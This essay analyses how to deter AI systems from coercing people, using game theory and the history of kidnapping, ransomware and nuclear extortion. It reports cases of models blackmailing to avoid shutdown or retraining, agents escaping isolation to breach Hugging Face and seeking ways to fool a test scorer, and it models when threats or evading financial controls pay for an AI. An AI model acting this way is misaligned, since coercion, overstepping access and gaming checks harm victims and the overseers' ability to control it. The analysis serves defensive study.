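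Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. The result is less alarming if the AI can fail and failure means immediate deletion. The table shows how likely success must then be for confrontation to be worthwhile for the AI, assuming γ = 0.99 and no other losses from confrontation.

| Risk of shutdown at each step if the AI cooperates | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed for confrontation to pay |
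|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1% |

An AI with little to fear from cooperating needs to be almost certain of victory before it rebels, but a 1 percent chance of victory is enough for one that expects to be deleted at the next step, because it has almost nothing to lose. Claude Opus 4 was in roughly that position in the blackmail test, so threatening it with deletion would have added no deterrent. Criminal law has the same problem when robbery carries the death penalty, since the robber then has no legal reason to spare a witness.

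The risk in Saklakov's model falls on an AI that cooperates, so it is not a punishment. Shutdown can deter threats only if it is much more likely after a threat than after good behaviour. A developer could store retired AI systems and delete only those that had threatened someone. That would help only if the AI preferred storage to deletion and believed the developer's promise. Thompson would call the second condition a question of credibility, and Salib and Goldstein would expect a wary AI to doubt the promise.

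It is also unclear what a shutdown would take away. Many copies of a model may be running at once, so ending one conversation leaves the other copies running. A system trying to preserve the model as a whole might willingly give up one copy, and a system concerned only with its current task would have no reason to care what happened to later versions.

One response is to build short-sighted systems. In Saklakov's model, an AI with γ at 0.5 never gains from confrontation, even if it has a 50 percent chance of shutdown at every step. Thompson warns that short-sightedness may backfire, because a powerful AI with no interest in the future would take whatever it could at once. A system too short-sighted to rebel would also be nearly indifferent to delayed punishment. A penalty of 100 that arrives ten steps after the offence counts as about 90 to an AI with γ at 0.99, but only 0.1 to one with γ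 at 0.5.

### Punishing the people behind the system

People and companies do value money and freedom. The Max Planck Institute project treats only humans as proper candidates for punishment, either for failing to build in a compliance mechanism or for delegating carelessly. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign developers the main responsibility for preventing most kinds of misconduct in their study. For coercion of outsiders, such as the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, they assign it to the operator who runs the agent. They leave legal liability to the courts.

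A fine on the developer affects how much it spends on testing and whether it releases the AI system at all. This should reduce the number of coercive systems without deterring the ones that remain, because the fine doesn't enter into a system's own decisions. Developers might also train their systems to care about the company's losses. But a system that knew its developer would be fined for its misconduct could use that knowledge to threaten to do something illegal unless the company kept it running.

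The people behind an AI system can be hard to punish, for familiar reasons. The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer came forward anonymously, so he would be hard to fine. Developers are easier to find, but they control most of the evidence. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases the company disclosed. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines the term so narrowly that nearly all the 2026 incidents appear to fall outside the law.

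Heavy fines could make this worse by giving developers a reason not to look. Competition law offers a partial remedy. As Idowu and colleagues recount, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. A regulator could similarly reduce the penalty for a developer that reported its own system's threats before anyone else did.

### Whether retraining is punishment

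After an AI system threatens someone, its developer is more likely to retrain it than to fine it or switch it off for good. Retraining resembles punishment because it follows an offence and the system might have acted to avoid it. GPT-4.1, which blackmailed the executive only when it had a goal to defend, might treat retraining much as it treated replacement. The prospect of retraining could deter such a system from making threats or give it a reason to make one.

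The effect of retraining, though, is closer to that of removing the offender. If it works, the system stops making threats because its dispositions have changed, whether or not it expected a penalty. So retraining could work even on a model that was only acting out a story about evil AI and never weighed the consequences.

Removal may be easier with software than with kidnappers. The police have to find each member of a gang, whereas a developer can replace every copy of a model on its own servers in one update. It can't replace copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. A successful update also wouldn't deter the next model, which a different company may have trained. The developer also has to confirm that retraining removed the behaviour and not just its visible signs, the problem Baker and colleagues ran into.

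### How to test whether announced sanctions work

Researchers could adapt the experiment on refusal by varying what the model reads about penalties instead of the executive's record, without changing the model's training. In every version, the executive would have a record of giving in often, and company documents would describe what happens to systems that make threats. The researchers would vary the penalty's severity, from a note in a log to permanent loss of access or deletion, and its probability, from 5 to 95 percent.

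If a model weighs penalties, it should make fewer threats as the expected penalty rises. If it is only following what it takes to be a rule, the note in the log should reduce threats about as much as deletion does. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Claude Opus 4.7 carried out an attack significantly less often when there were signs that the attack was unauthorised, with no penalty involved. Some versions of the test should therefore forbid threats without attaching a penalty, and others should attach a penalty without forbidding threats.

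Half of the models should also be told that the company will delete them the next day whatever they do. If these models reason as Saklakov's agent does, an announced deletion should have no effect on them. With 400 runs of each version, a fall in the threat rate from 60 to 50 percent would be nearly three standard errors and so unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers would have to count other tactics, as in the experiment on refusal, and repeat the test with documents saying that nobody monitors the system's messages. If open threats fell but other tactics rose, or if the effect vanished when the documents said nobody was monitoring, the sanction would only have taught the model to be more careful.

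## Whether the coercer comes back

If nobody can punish an AI system for making threats, refusal is the only deterrent. If the coercer can't predict a refusal before it makes its first threat, refusing can only deter later threats. The victim accepts a larger loss today so that later coercers will expect to gain nothing, and that extra loss achieves nothing if no later threats were coming.

### When refusal is worth its cost

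Let L be the harm a victim suffers by refusing and D the cost of conceding. Refusing costs her L − D more today. In return she avoids later demands worth

G = d/(1 − d) × n × D

Here n is the number of demands that her refusal averts in each later period, and d is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. The fraction d/(1 − d) is the sum of the weights on all later periods, d + d² + d³ and so on. She should refuse when L − D is less than G.

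Suppose the victim loses 1 by conceding and 5 by refusing, d is 0.9, and a refusal averts one demand per period. Refusing then loses her an extra 4 today but saves her 9 later, so she should refuse. In a one-shot interaction, n and G are both zero, so she should concede. A less patient victim, with d below 0.8, should also concede even if the demands will never stop, because G is then less than 4.

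The answer depends on whose losses count. A family that refuses a kidnapper bears all of L, while most of the benefit goes to the families he would have targeted next. So n is close to zero for the family, but it may be large for a government that counts every family's losses. This helps explain why families pay ransoms in countries whose governments refuse to.

It is hard to know how many demands a refusal will avert. If it averted only four in ten, G would fall to 3.6 and conceding would be better. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) derives a condition of the same form for a firm that can start a price war to keep rivals out of its markets. It also shows that the same payoffs allow a second stable pattern, in which rivals always enter and the firm never fights, whatever happened before. If coercers likewise expect the victim to concede regardless of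 what she did last time, she loses 4 by refusing and averts no further demands.

### The chain-store paradox

The formula assumes that threats could continue forever. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed what can go wrong when everyone knows which round is the last. In his example, as retold in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel 1986), a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. One town at a time, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1 elsewhere. If the rival enters, each earns 2 if the chain shares the market and nothing if it starts a price war.

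Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. If it fought seven and that kept out the next nine, it would earn 9 × 5 = 45 from those nine towns, compared with 20 × 2 = 40 from sharing all 20 markets.

But in the twentieth town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market, and the rival there will enter. Fighting in the nineteenth town cannot change that, so the chain will share the market there too, and the nineteenth rival, who can work this out, will also enter. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and every town before it. If everyone reasons perfectly, all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence more plausible.

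A government certain to face exactly 20 kidnappings would be in the chain's position. It would pay in the last case, and therefore in all of them. Most governments don't know when threats will end, so they can't reason backward from that point. A company that will switch off all its AI agents on a published date can, at least for threats from those agents.

### A small chance that the defender is stubborn

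Selten's argument requires every rival to be certain that the chain would rather share a market than fight. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, let the rivals suspect that the chain might enjoy fighting. However slight the suspicion, a chain that would rather share then gains by fighting in all but the last few towns. If it shared a market even once, every later rival would know its preference and enter. Milgrom and Roberts reach the same result by supposing that the chain might follow a fixed rule to fight every rival, which is closer to a no-concessions policy.

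The reason is easiest to see with a coercer who gains 50 if his target concedes and loses 50 if it refuses. He makes a threat only if he thinks the chance of refusal is below one half. If the target refuses anyway, his estimate of the chance that it is truly stubborn at least doubles. If coercers start with an estimate of one in a thousand, ten such refusals are enough to make them certain. Coercers can foresee this, so with ten or more encounters still to come, even the first coercer makes no threat.

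More generally, let b be the coercer's gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and his loss from failure, which is 0.5 in the example. Kreps and Wilson show that rivals stay away as long as the chance of stubbornness exceeds b raised to the power of the number of encounters left, including the current one. The table applies their rule to coercers with less to lose.

| Chance that the target is truly stubborn | Coercer risks 50 to gain 50 | Coercer risks 10 to gain 90 | Coercer risks 1 to gain 99 |
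|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 encounters | 22 encounters | 230 encounters |
| 1 in 100 | 7 encounters | 44 encounters | 459 encounters |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 encounters | 66 encounters | 688 encounters |

The last column applies to an AI system that loses almost nothing by sending a threatening email. A slight suspicion that the target is stubborn still deters such a system, but only if the target expects to face hundreds of threats. If the system loses nothing when a threat fails, that suspicion won't deter it, however many threats the target expects.

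The target also has to be patient. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary target that cares too little about the future concedes to the first threat. With L at 5 and D at 1, their threshold for d is again 0.8. Milgrom and Roberts add that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, and they expect this to hold well beyond price wars. A cloud provider that receives threats every week therefore has more reason to refuse than a small firm that receives one in a decade.

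These results depend on the assumption that one public concession permanently ruins the target's reputation, which Kreps and Wilson admit building into their model. They also suspect that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing what the players are unsure about, and they say that game theory doesn't help with that choice. So the model shows that a reputation for refusing could deter threats, but whether real coercers have the suspicion the model requires is an empirical question.

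### The extortionist's own reputation

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs also need repetition, because people pay a ransom only if they have some hope that the criminal will keep his side of the bargain. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a criminal who attacks a new victim in each period. Once a victim has paid, returning her files only costs him money, since he may have to guide her through unlocking them. If victims cannot tell one gang from another, his conduct barely affects what the next victim believes. He then does best to keep the money and return nothing, so victims who understand this will not pay.

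The result changes if victims can identify the gang and would never trust it again after one betrayal. Suppose the files' value to victims ranges from 0 to 1, and returning them costs the criminal 0.01. He should return them as long as he values profit in the next period at more than about 2 percent of the same profit now. A gang whose reputation rests on a long record can cheat occasionally, because a few betrayals hardly change the average.

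Among ransomware strains, CryptoLocker had a good reputation for returning files and WannaCry had a bad one. Cartwright and Cartwright regard a strain like CryptoLocker as the greater danger, because victims have reason to pay and the business can last. Its success may attract imitators, who can exploit the trust it has earned without returning anything. The Cartwrights suggest that the police publicise a strain's bad reputation. The evidence they cite suggested that, across all strains, about half of the victims who paid recovered their data.

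A promise of silence is even harder to trust than a promise to return files, as *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* points out, because the victim cannot check whether the attacker has kept stolen data confidential. The AI system in Anthropic's blackmail test made the executive such a promise. If he expected never to deal with it again, he would have to allow for the chance that it would expose him anyway. With L at 5 and D at 1, conceding is still better unless he puts that chance above 80 percent. He might well put it lower, because a system that had avoided its shutdown would gain little by exposing him and might provoke another attempt to shut it down.

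Copies of one AI model would have trouble earning victims' trust. Victims could hardly tell them apart, so all the copies would share a reputation, and a copy that cared only about its own task would have no reason to protect it. By Cartwright and Cartwright's reasoning, such a copy would break its promises whenever keeping them interfered with its task, and victims who knew this would have less reason to concede. They would have more reason to concede if the copies cared about one another's success or could make promises they couldn't break.

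### What counts as repetition for an AI system

Refusing to concede can be worthwhile even if the same coercer never comes back. In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, fighting works equally well for the chain whether it faces one rival 20 times or 20 rivals once each, because each rival sees what happened to the earlier ones. Even if Claude Opus 4 had never dealt with the executive again, his company would presumably have kept using AI systems, and his answer could have mattered if a later system had learned of it.

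An AI system may instead seek a single decisive gain, such as enough computing power or control to make further demands unnecessary. Refusing then averts no later threats, so G is zero. G is also zero if the threatened harm would end all future dealings. A system seeking a decisive gain also has no reputation to protect, so it has less reason to keep its word once it has won. Refusing may still be better, because handing over decisive control may itself be a disaster. If D is greater than L, refusing is better even in a one-shot interaction.

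Threats from many copies of one model do not always count as many rounds. If 1,000 copies threaten 1,000 companies on the same morning, and none can see the others' results, every refusal comes too late to influence any of the threats, so the companies have in effect played one round. But if the copies write their results to a shared memory, the copies that run the next day can learn from all 1,000 answers.

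A population of AI systems that shared its results in this way could learn faster than kidnappers, who depend on news and rumour. It could also keep a list of which companies concede, then return to those and avoid the ones that refuse, unlike kidnappers who take whichever foreigner they come across. Refusing would then protect a company, though partly by sending the threats to other companies.

Successive models learn more slowly, because a company's refusal might reach the next model only after a developer has collected the records and trained on them. In the earlier example, where G was 9, the benefit began in the next period. If it began only after eight periods, G would be 4.3, just above the extra cost of 4. After nine it would be 3.9, and paying would be better. Incomplete records also reduce the benefit. Even with no delay, refusing has to avert at least 45 percent of later demands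 to be worthwhile. A system that can search the web might avoid the delay by reading about earlier refusals before deciding whether to make a threat.

Repetition can also make a coercer more stubborn. In a second version of Kreps and Wilson's model, neither side knows how tough the other is. If both expect to meet again, each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, although both lose in the meantime. If only one side expects future encounters, the other has little reason to fight hard. A lone AI system that cared only about its present task would therefore gain nothing by carrying out a threat that set back that task, just to show that it follows through. A copy that cared whether later copies succeeded might do so, because people would then take the next copy's threats more seriously.

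### Whether a record of refusals would reach later models

Governments and companies could try to speed up this learning by publishing their refusals, in the hope that developers would include the text in training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest evidence on whether that would work. The team trained several language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

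One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most mentions of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One version's invented documents showed AI systems misbehaving when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving well.

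Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful action to choose from. The harmful action usually offered the AI an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents had not covered. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

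| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI misbehaving added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The models then went through the same further training to turn them into chat assistants. Under a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI then chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about AI misbehaving also did better than the ordinary one. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training produced most of the benefit.

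This is good evidence that text about AI can shape how later models behave, and that the effect can survive further training. A public record of refusals could deter later models only if that is true. But Tice and colleagues varied what the AI systems in the documents did, not how people responded to them, and their models seem to have picked up a pattern of conduct. For deterrence to work, a model must also infer from the record that threats usually fail, and then decide not to make one. A model that had read many accounts of people refusing AI systems' threats might learn only that AI systems threaten people.

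The results suggest this danger is real but limited. Adding documents about misbehaviour raised the rate of harmful choices by 6 percentage points in similar situations and had no effect in the others. An account in which an AI considers a threat, expects a refusal and drops the idea might be safer than a bare list of threats and refusals. Many of the good examples in the study were roughly like this, with the AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it.

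The amount of text is a bigger obstacle. The invented documents added about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to the initial training. A thousand incident reports of 1,000 tokens each would add only 1 million, which is 5,000 times less. The effect might not need so much text, and Tice and colleagues leave open how much a larger model would need. If it does need that much, developers would have to add many more documents on purpose, and they could then train models directly on examples of AI systems that don't make threats.

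The record would also be incomplete, because some victims would concede in secret. A model trained on it would overestimate how often people refuse, which would help deter threats until the model had access to private records showing who had conceded.

The study is also limited because choosing between two written actions is much simpler than running a company's email account, and because its models did not go through the more intensive training that leading developers now use. Its design would still suit a direct test, in which researchers give two models the same stories about AI systems making threats, except that people refuse in one set and pay in the other. If the model that read about refusals made fewer threats, that would be the first sign that a reputation for refusing can pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. If both models made threats equally often, victims would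 have to make their refusals known in other ways, such as in the documents that an AI system reads while it works.

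## What an AI coercer wants, if not cash

A record of refusals can discourage only a coercer who needs the victim's agreement. Ransomware gangs and many kidnappers need it because they want money, and this need makes them vulnerable in ways an AI system might not be.

### What a need for cash gives the defender

Money is divisible, so a family that cannot raise $1 million can offer $200,000. An industry has grown up around such bargaining. Kroll Associates, an investigation firm, responded to a kidnapping about once every two weeks in the 1990s, and at one point was helping with nine ransom negotiations.

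Ransom payments can also be traced and blocked. Ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrency transactions appear on a public ledger. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the tracing company Chainalysis collects the gangs' account addresses from ransom notes, dark-web posts and firms that help victims. Investigators can then follow a payment to the exchange where the gang tries to convert it into ordinary currency, and the exchange can freeze it. Governments can also ban payments. To get around these controls, criminals need launderers, whom the police can also target. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks.

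Victims have also become much less willing to pay. Chainalysis's figures, reported in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*, show the payment rate falling from 78.9 percent in 2022 to 62.8 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that claimed attacks nevertheless rose by 50 percent in 2025. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for the year and expected the total to reach $900 million, compared with $892 million for 2024. On these figures, gangs earned 33 to 39 percent less per claimed attack than the year before.

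Chainalysis called the fall in payments "a major win" because attackers now do more work for less money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Attacks may have increased anyway because they are cheap. SANS reports that in 2025 dark-web sellers asked about $671 on average for access to a victim's network. The median ransom payment was $59,556, so a gang would recover the price of access if about one victim in 89 paid. Staff, launderers and the risk of prison raise the break-even rate, but for many gangs it is evidently still below 28 percent.

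All these totals are uncertain. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) points out that tracing firms report only what they can prove with more than 99 percent accuracy, so the true amounts are probably much larger. Gangs may also exaggerate how many companies they have attacked.

### Concessions that pass through no bank

AI systems in tests and real incidents have mostly sought things other than money. In the blackmail tests they sought to have a shutdown cancelled, and in the two open-source incidents they sought approval of code. People who favour trading with AI systems expect them to ask for computing power. A system that would blackmail someone to protect its goals might also demand that its developer not retrain it. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that when they say an AI system "sought" something, they mean only that its written reasoning contained that aim, not that it has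 a mind. A defender can compare the possible concessions without deciding whether AI systems have minds.

| Concession | Can the victim offer less? | Would an outsider notice? | Can the victim take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Yes | Often, at a bank or exchange | Sometimes, if someone freezes it in time |
| Continued operation | Yes, a short delay | No | Yes, while people still control the system |
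| No retraining | Yes, a short delay | No | Yes, while people still control the system |
| Access to data or networks | Yes, partial access | Rarely | Not what the system has already copied |
| Approval of code | Perhaps a smaller change | Yes, if the project is public | Not from every computer that has installed it |
| Computing power | Yes, fewer hours | Yes, the company that supplies it | Future hours only |

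Of the concessions an AI might demand, computing power is the most like cash, because suppliers meter it and can cut it off. A cancelled shutdown is the least like cash, because no bank handles it and nobody outside the company has a chance to block it. It also looks like an ordinary business decision, since companies postpone shutdowns and retraining for many reasons. An auditor who found an old model still running could not tell from that alone that somebody had given in to blackmail.

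Access can be very hard to take back. In late June 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests gained administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials, but by 13 July agents had taken control of the replacement store through a different flaw. On 19 July, agents running on another model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to get back in. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. Nobody had conceded this access to the agents, but a company that granted access under threat could find it just as hard to take back.

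Approving code can also be hard to undo, because a maintainer can delete the code from the project but not from the computers of people who have already installed it. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention that a Claude model published a malicious package during a security exercise, and 15 machines installed it.

Demands for something other than cash do have one advantage for the defender. If a company refuses to pay a gang that wants money, the gang can move on to one that will, and many of the kidnappers Jenkins studied did not care who paid them. A system trying to avoid shutdown can get what it wants only from the few people able to cancel the shutdown. If they all refuse, the concession rate for that demand is zero, even if other companies give in to their own systems.

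Developers may also be able to remove the motive for a threat. In each group of incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, an agent had a goal, found the approved route blocked and used its own instead. They recommend setting feasible goals and giving agents an approved way to stop. An agent that can report a task as impossible without penalty has less reason to pressure anyone. Offering this option to every agent in advance concedes nothing to a threat, though it would do little about a system that acts to avoid shutdown.

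### Taking instead of threatening

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and making someone hand it over by threatening to hurt them. An attacker who is strong enough can take something without the victim's cooperation, but coercion works only if the victim fears the threat enough to choose to comply. For example, a burglar needs to threaten a safe's owner only if he can't open the safe without being told the combination.

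A system that can take what it wants has no reason to ask for it. Threats will probably come mainly from systems that can hurt people but still need something from them, like the model in the blackmail test, which controlled an email account but apparently couldn't prevent its own shutdown.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is an example of AI agents trying to take what they want. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks are probably impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how agents stuck on such tasks looked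 for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They reached private data and code between 11 and 13 July, using login credentials they had found on the internet and flaws in the company's systems.

Some agents had first applied for access to private datasets in the ordinary way, and a few received it. METR and OpenAI describe no threat against Hugging Face and no demand. One agent suggested to the others that it email a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering. In that exchange, at least, the agents kept to a limit on contacting people, though they ignored the limits on hacking.

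OpenAI's and METR's reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR used AI agents to analyse the records of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. They classified about 60 percent as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

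If METR is right, Hugging Face could not have bought off most of the agents that attacked it. The agents had already worked out the codes they needed, but believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They were searching Hugging Face for clues about this check, which, according to METR, OpenAI had not switched on.

A policy of refusal does nothing against an attack like this because there is no demand to refuse. The victim also doesn't get the warning a threat would provide. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced its models' role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

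Refusal could even encourage break-ins. Suppose a system values some data at 100. Making a threat takes effort equal to 1 on the same scale, while a break-in takes 5 and succeeds one time in five, for an expected gain of 15. If 30 percent of companies give in to threats, a threat has an expected gain of 29, so the system makes one. If more companies refuse and only 10 percent give in, the expected gain from a threat falls to 9, so the system breaks in instead. The refusals have roughly halved its expected gain without stopping it. A fall in threats would therefore be poor evidence that refusal works, unless break-ins had stayed level or fallen too.

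### Threats that pay even when refused

Some coercers make demands but do not need anyone to meet them. RAND studied hostage-takings in the 1970s and found that terrorists won worldwide publicity and caused political crises even when governments refused their demands. Jenkins adds that some terrorists make demands they know the government will reject, so that they can kill the hostages and blame the government for being stubborn. In Lebanon in the 1980s, the captors of Father Martin Jenco, an American priest, wanted the release of comrades imprisoned in Kuwait. They held him for 18 months and did not get it, but in that time having hostages made them important in the civil war and protected them from American retaliation.

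Even a very small side benefit could be enough to make threats worthwhile for an AI system. The unpunished coercer described earlier spends only 1 on each threat and breaks even when 1 percent of its victims give in. If the side benefit of a refused threat is worth more than 1 to it, it gains even when nobody gives in.

Delay is one such benefit. Suppose a system values a cancelled shutdown at 100 and each extra day of operation at 2, and loses 1 by making a threat. If the company refuses its demand but postpones the shutdown for a day to investigate, the system still comes out ahead by 1. If the company investigates without changing the schedule, the system gains nothing from a refusal, and the break-even rate returns to 1 percent. Bringing the shutdown forward by a day would raise the rate to about 3 percent. Similarly, a system that wants to hold up a project achieves part of its goal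 if its threat makes staff stop work for a week, even before anyone answers the demand.

A failed threat can also give other agents information. During the ExploitGym test, agents with little time left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated but agreed to do the same after others urged it on. According to METR, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An AI system that expected a refusal might likewise threaten a company to find out who answers, how quickly, and what they do first. If that knowledge were worth only 0.01 to each of 200 other agents, the total benefit would be 2, twice what the system lost by making the threat. OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack to work with other agents, so a system without that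 training might care less about helping them.

A company can reduce this benefit by saying little about how it handled a particular threat. This conflicts with publishing refusals to build a reputation, but the company could still announce its rule and report how many threats it had refused. Terrorists who want attention are a harder problem, because even news of a refusal gives them attention.

### When an AI system needs money

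An AI system that has to rent servers or hire people needs cash, or something it can exchange for cash, so it faces the same controls as a ransomware gang. Exchanges can freeze its funds, and server companies can ask who their customer is. The police can arrest anyone it hires to open an account or collect a payment.

These controls would matter more than the payment rate, because the system might not need much money. If it could run on ten rented servers at $2 an hour each, it would need about $175,000 a year, or roughly three median ransoms. At the 2025 payment rate, it could expect three payments from about 11 victims. Even if only one victim in a hundred paid, it would need about 300 victims, which is not many for a system that can write a threat in seconds.

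But the rent comes due every month, and each payment gives investigators another chance to find the system. If they had a 5 percent chance each time, they would have a 46 percent chance of finding it within a year.

A capable system might steal computing power instead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. They lost access after only about four days, when Hugging Face contacted Modal. A system that wanted to keep running for years might find renting safer, but paying for it would expose the system to financial controls.

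## Threats of irreversible harm

A company that refuses to pay a ransomware gang may lose its files and some weeks of business, but it will survive to face other gangs. If it expects many more demands, refusing is in its interest even after the attack, so the gang has reason to believe it will refuse. A government threatened with the destruction of a city may do better to give in, even if it has announced a rule against conceding, and the coercer can see that. Writing an exception for catastrophes into the rule would be more honest, but coercers would then know what to threaten.

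An AI system that controls one email account can do limited damage, but one that runs a hospital network or a city's water supply might be able to threaten harm that nobody could undo.

### How likely the harm has to be

In the earlier calculation, the victim was certain to suffer the harm L if she refused. She did better to refuse when L − D was less than G, where D is the cost of conceding and G is the value of the later demands she averts. But the coercer may be bluffing, or may do the harm even after she concedes. Let p be the chance of harm after a refusal and r the chance of harm after a concession. If the harm would end all later dealings, she gains G only if she escapes it, so she should refuse when

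(p − r)L − D < (1 − p)G

Suppose L is 1,000, D is 1, G is 9 and a concession removes the risk entirely, so r is 0. If p is 10 percent, the left side is 99 and the right side is 8.1, so she should concede. If p is 0.1 percent, the left side is 0 and the right side is about 9, so she should refuse. The two sides are equal when p is just under 1 percent.

If conceding doesn't lower the risk, p − r is zero and refusing is better, even when the harm is almost certain. With these numbers, a concession that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worth making, whether the risk fell from 1 percent to 0 or from 60 percent to 59. So the victim needs to know how much conceding would reduce the risk, and the coercer has a strong incentive to mislead her about that.

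A coercer profits only if the victim believes it will do harm if she refuses and keep its word if she concedes. Erratic behaviour makes its threat more believable but its word less so. The coercer also loses nothing by claiming that it can do more harm. If L is 1,000,000, a risk of one in 100,000 is enough to justify conceding. Hardly anyone can tell that risk from one in a million, so a victim who applied the formula mechanically would concede to whoever claimed the greatest harm.

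Her concessions would also attract bluffers. If 10,000 bluffers could each demand 1, G would be closer to 10,000 than to 9, and refusing would be better at any risk below about 1 percent. A victim who treats a threat of catastrophe as a single event therefore underestimates G.

The person who decides whether to concede may also not be the one harmed. A company whose AI system threatened a city's water supply would bear only part of L, so it might refuse when the city's residents would want it to concede.

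A developer could try to estimate p by running copies of the system in a simulation, refusing their demands and counting how many carried out the threat. If none of 300 copies did, p would probably be below 1 percent, provided the copies behaved as the real system would. But they may behave differently if they suspect a test, since Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far less often when it stated that it was being tested.

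### What changed for hijackers in 2001

Hijackers usually demanded a different destination, and airlines took them there. According to Jenkins, nobody considered refusing, and the authorities planned to deal with the hijackers once the passengers were safe. Conceding meant a detour, with little risk to passengers afterward, since most hijackers wanted to land alive.

The practice survived the American no-concessions rule of 1973. When hijackers made political demands, the two policies conflicted, and passenger safety always came first. In 1976, Croatian separatists who had seized an American airliner demanded that five newspapers print their manifesto. The newspapers printed it, and the government didn't interfere. In 1985, hijackers who had forced another American airliner to land in Lebanon demanded the release of more than 700 prisoners held by Israel. Israel released some of them during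 the negotiations, while denying any connection to the hijacking, and 700 more after the last hostages were free.

On September 11, 2001, the hijackers used the planes as weapons. Obeying such hijackers doesn't protect the passengers, and it also endangers people on the ground. Jenkins writes that the government then had to consider shooting down a hijacked airliner, even though this would kill everyone on board. In the formula, r had risen to about the level of p, so there was no longer any reason to concede.

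Until that day, people had judged the risk of obeying hijackers by earlier hijackings. A company could make the same mistake with an AI system if it trusted a new model because earlier models had kept their promises, since the new model might have different goals. The attackers also needed control of an aircraft to do the greater harm. Giving an AI system access or control in return for a promise of safety could likewise raise r, but delaying its shutdown by an hour probably wouldn't.

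### Nuclear extortion in the 1970s

According to Gizmodo, someone threatened to blow up Orlando in October 1970 unless he received $1 million, and someone threatened to destroy Chicago in March 1973. The threat that changed American policy came in May 1974. Richelson's *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* describes a letter to the FBI threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the sender received $200,000.

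WGCU (2024) reports that scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories hurried to an airbase near Boston in response to the threat, but missed flights and equipment problems kept them from entering the city. The crisis ended when the FBI left out a bag of fake money. Reed describes the Boston threat and others from those years as hoaxes.

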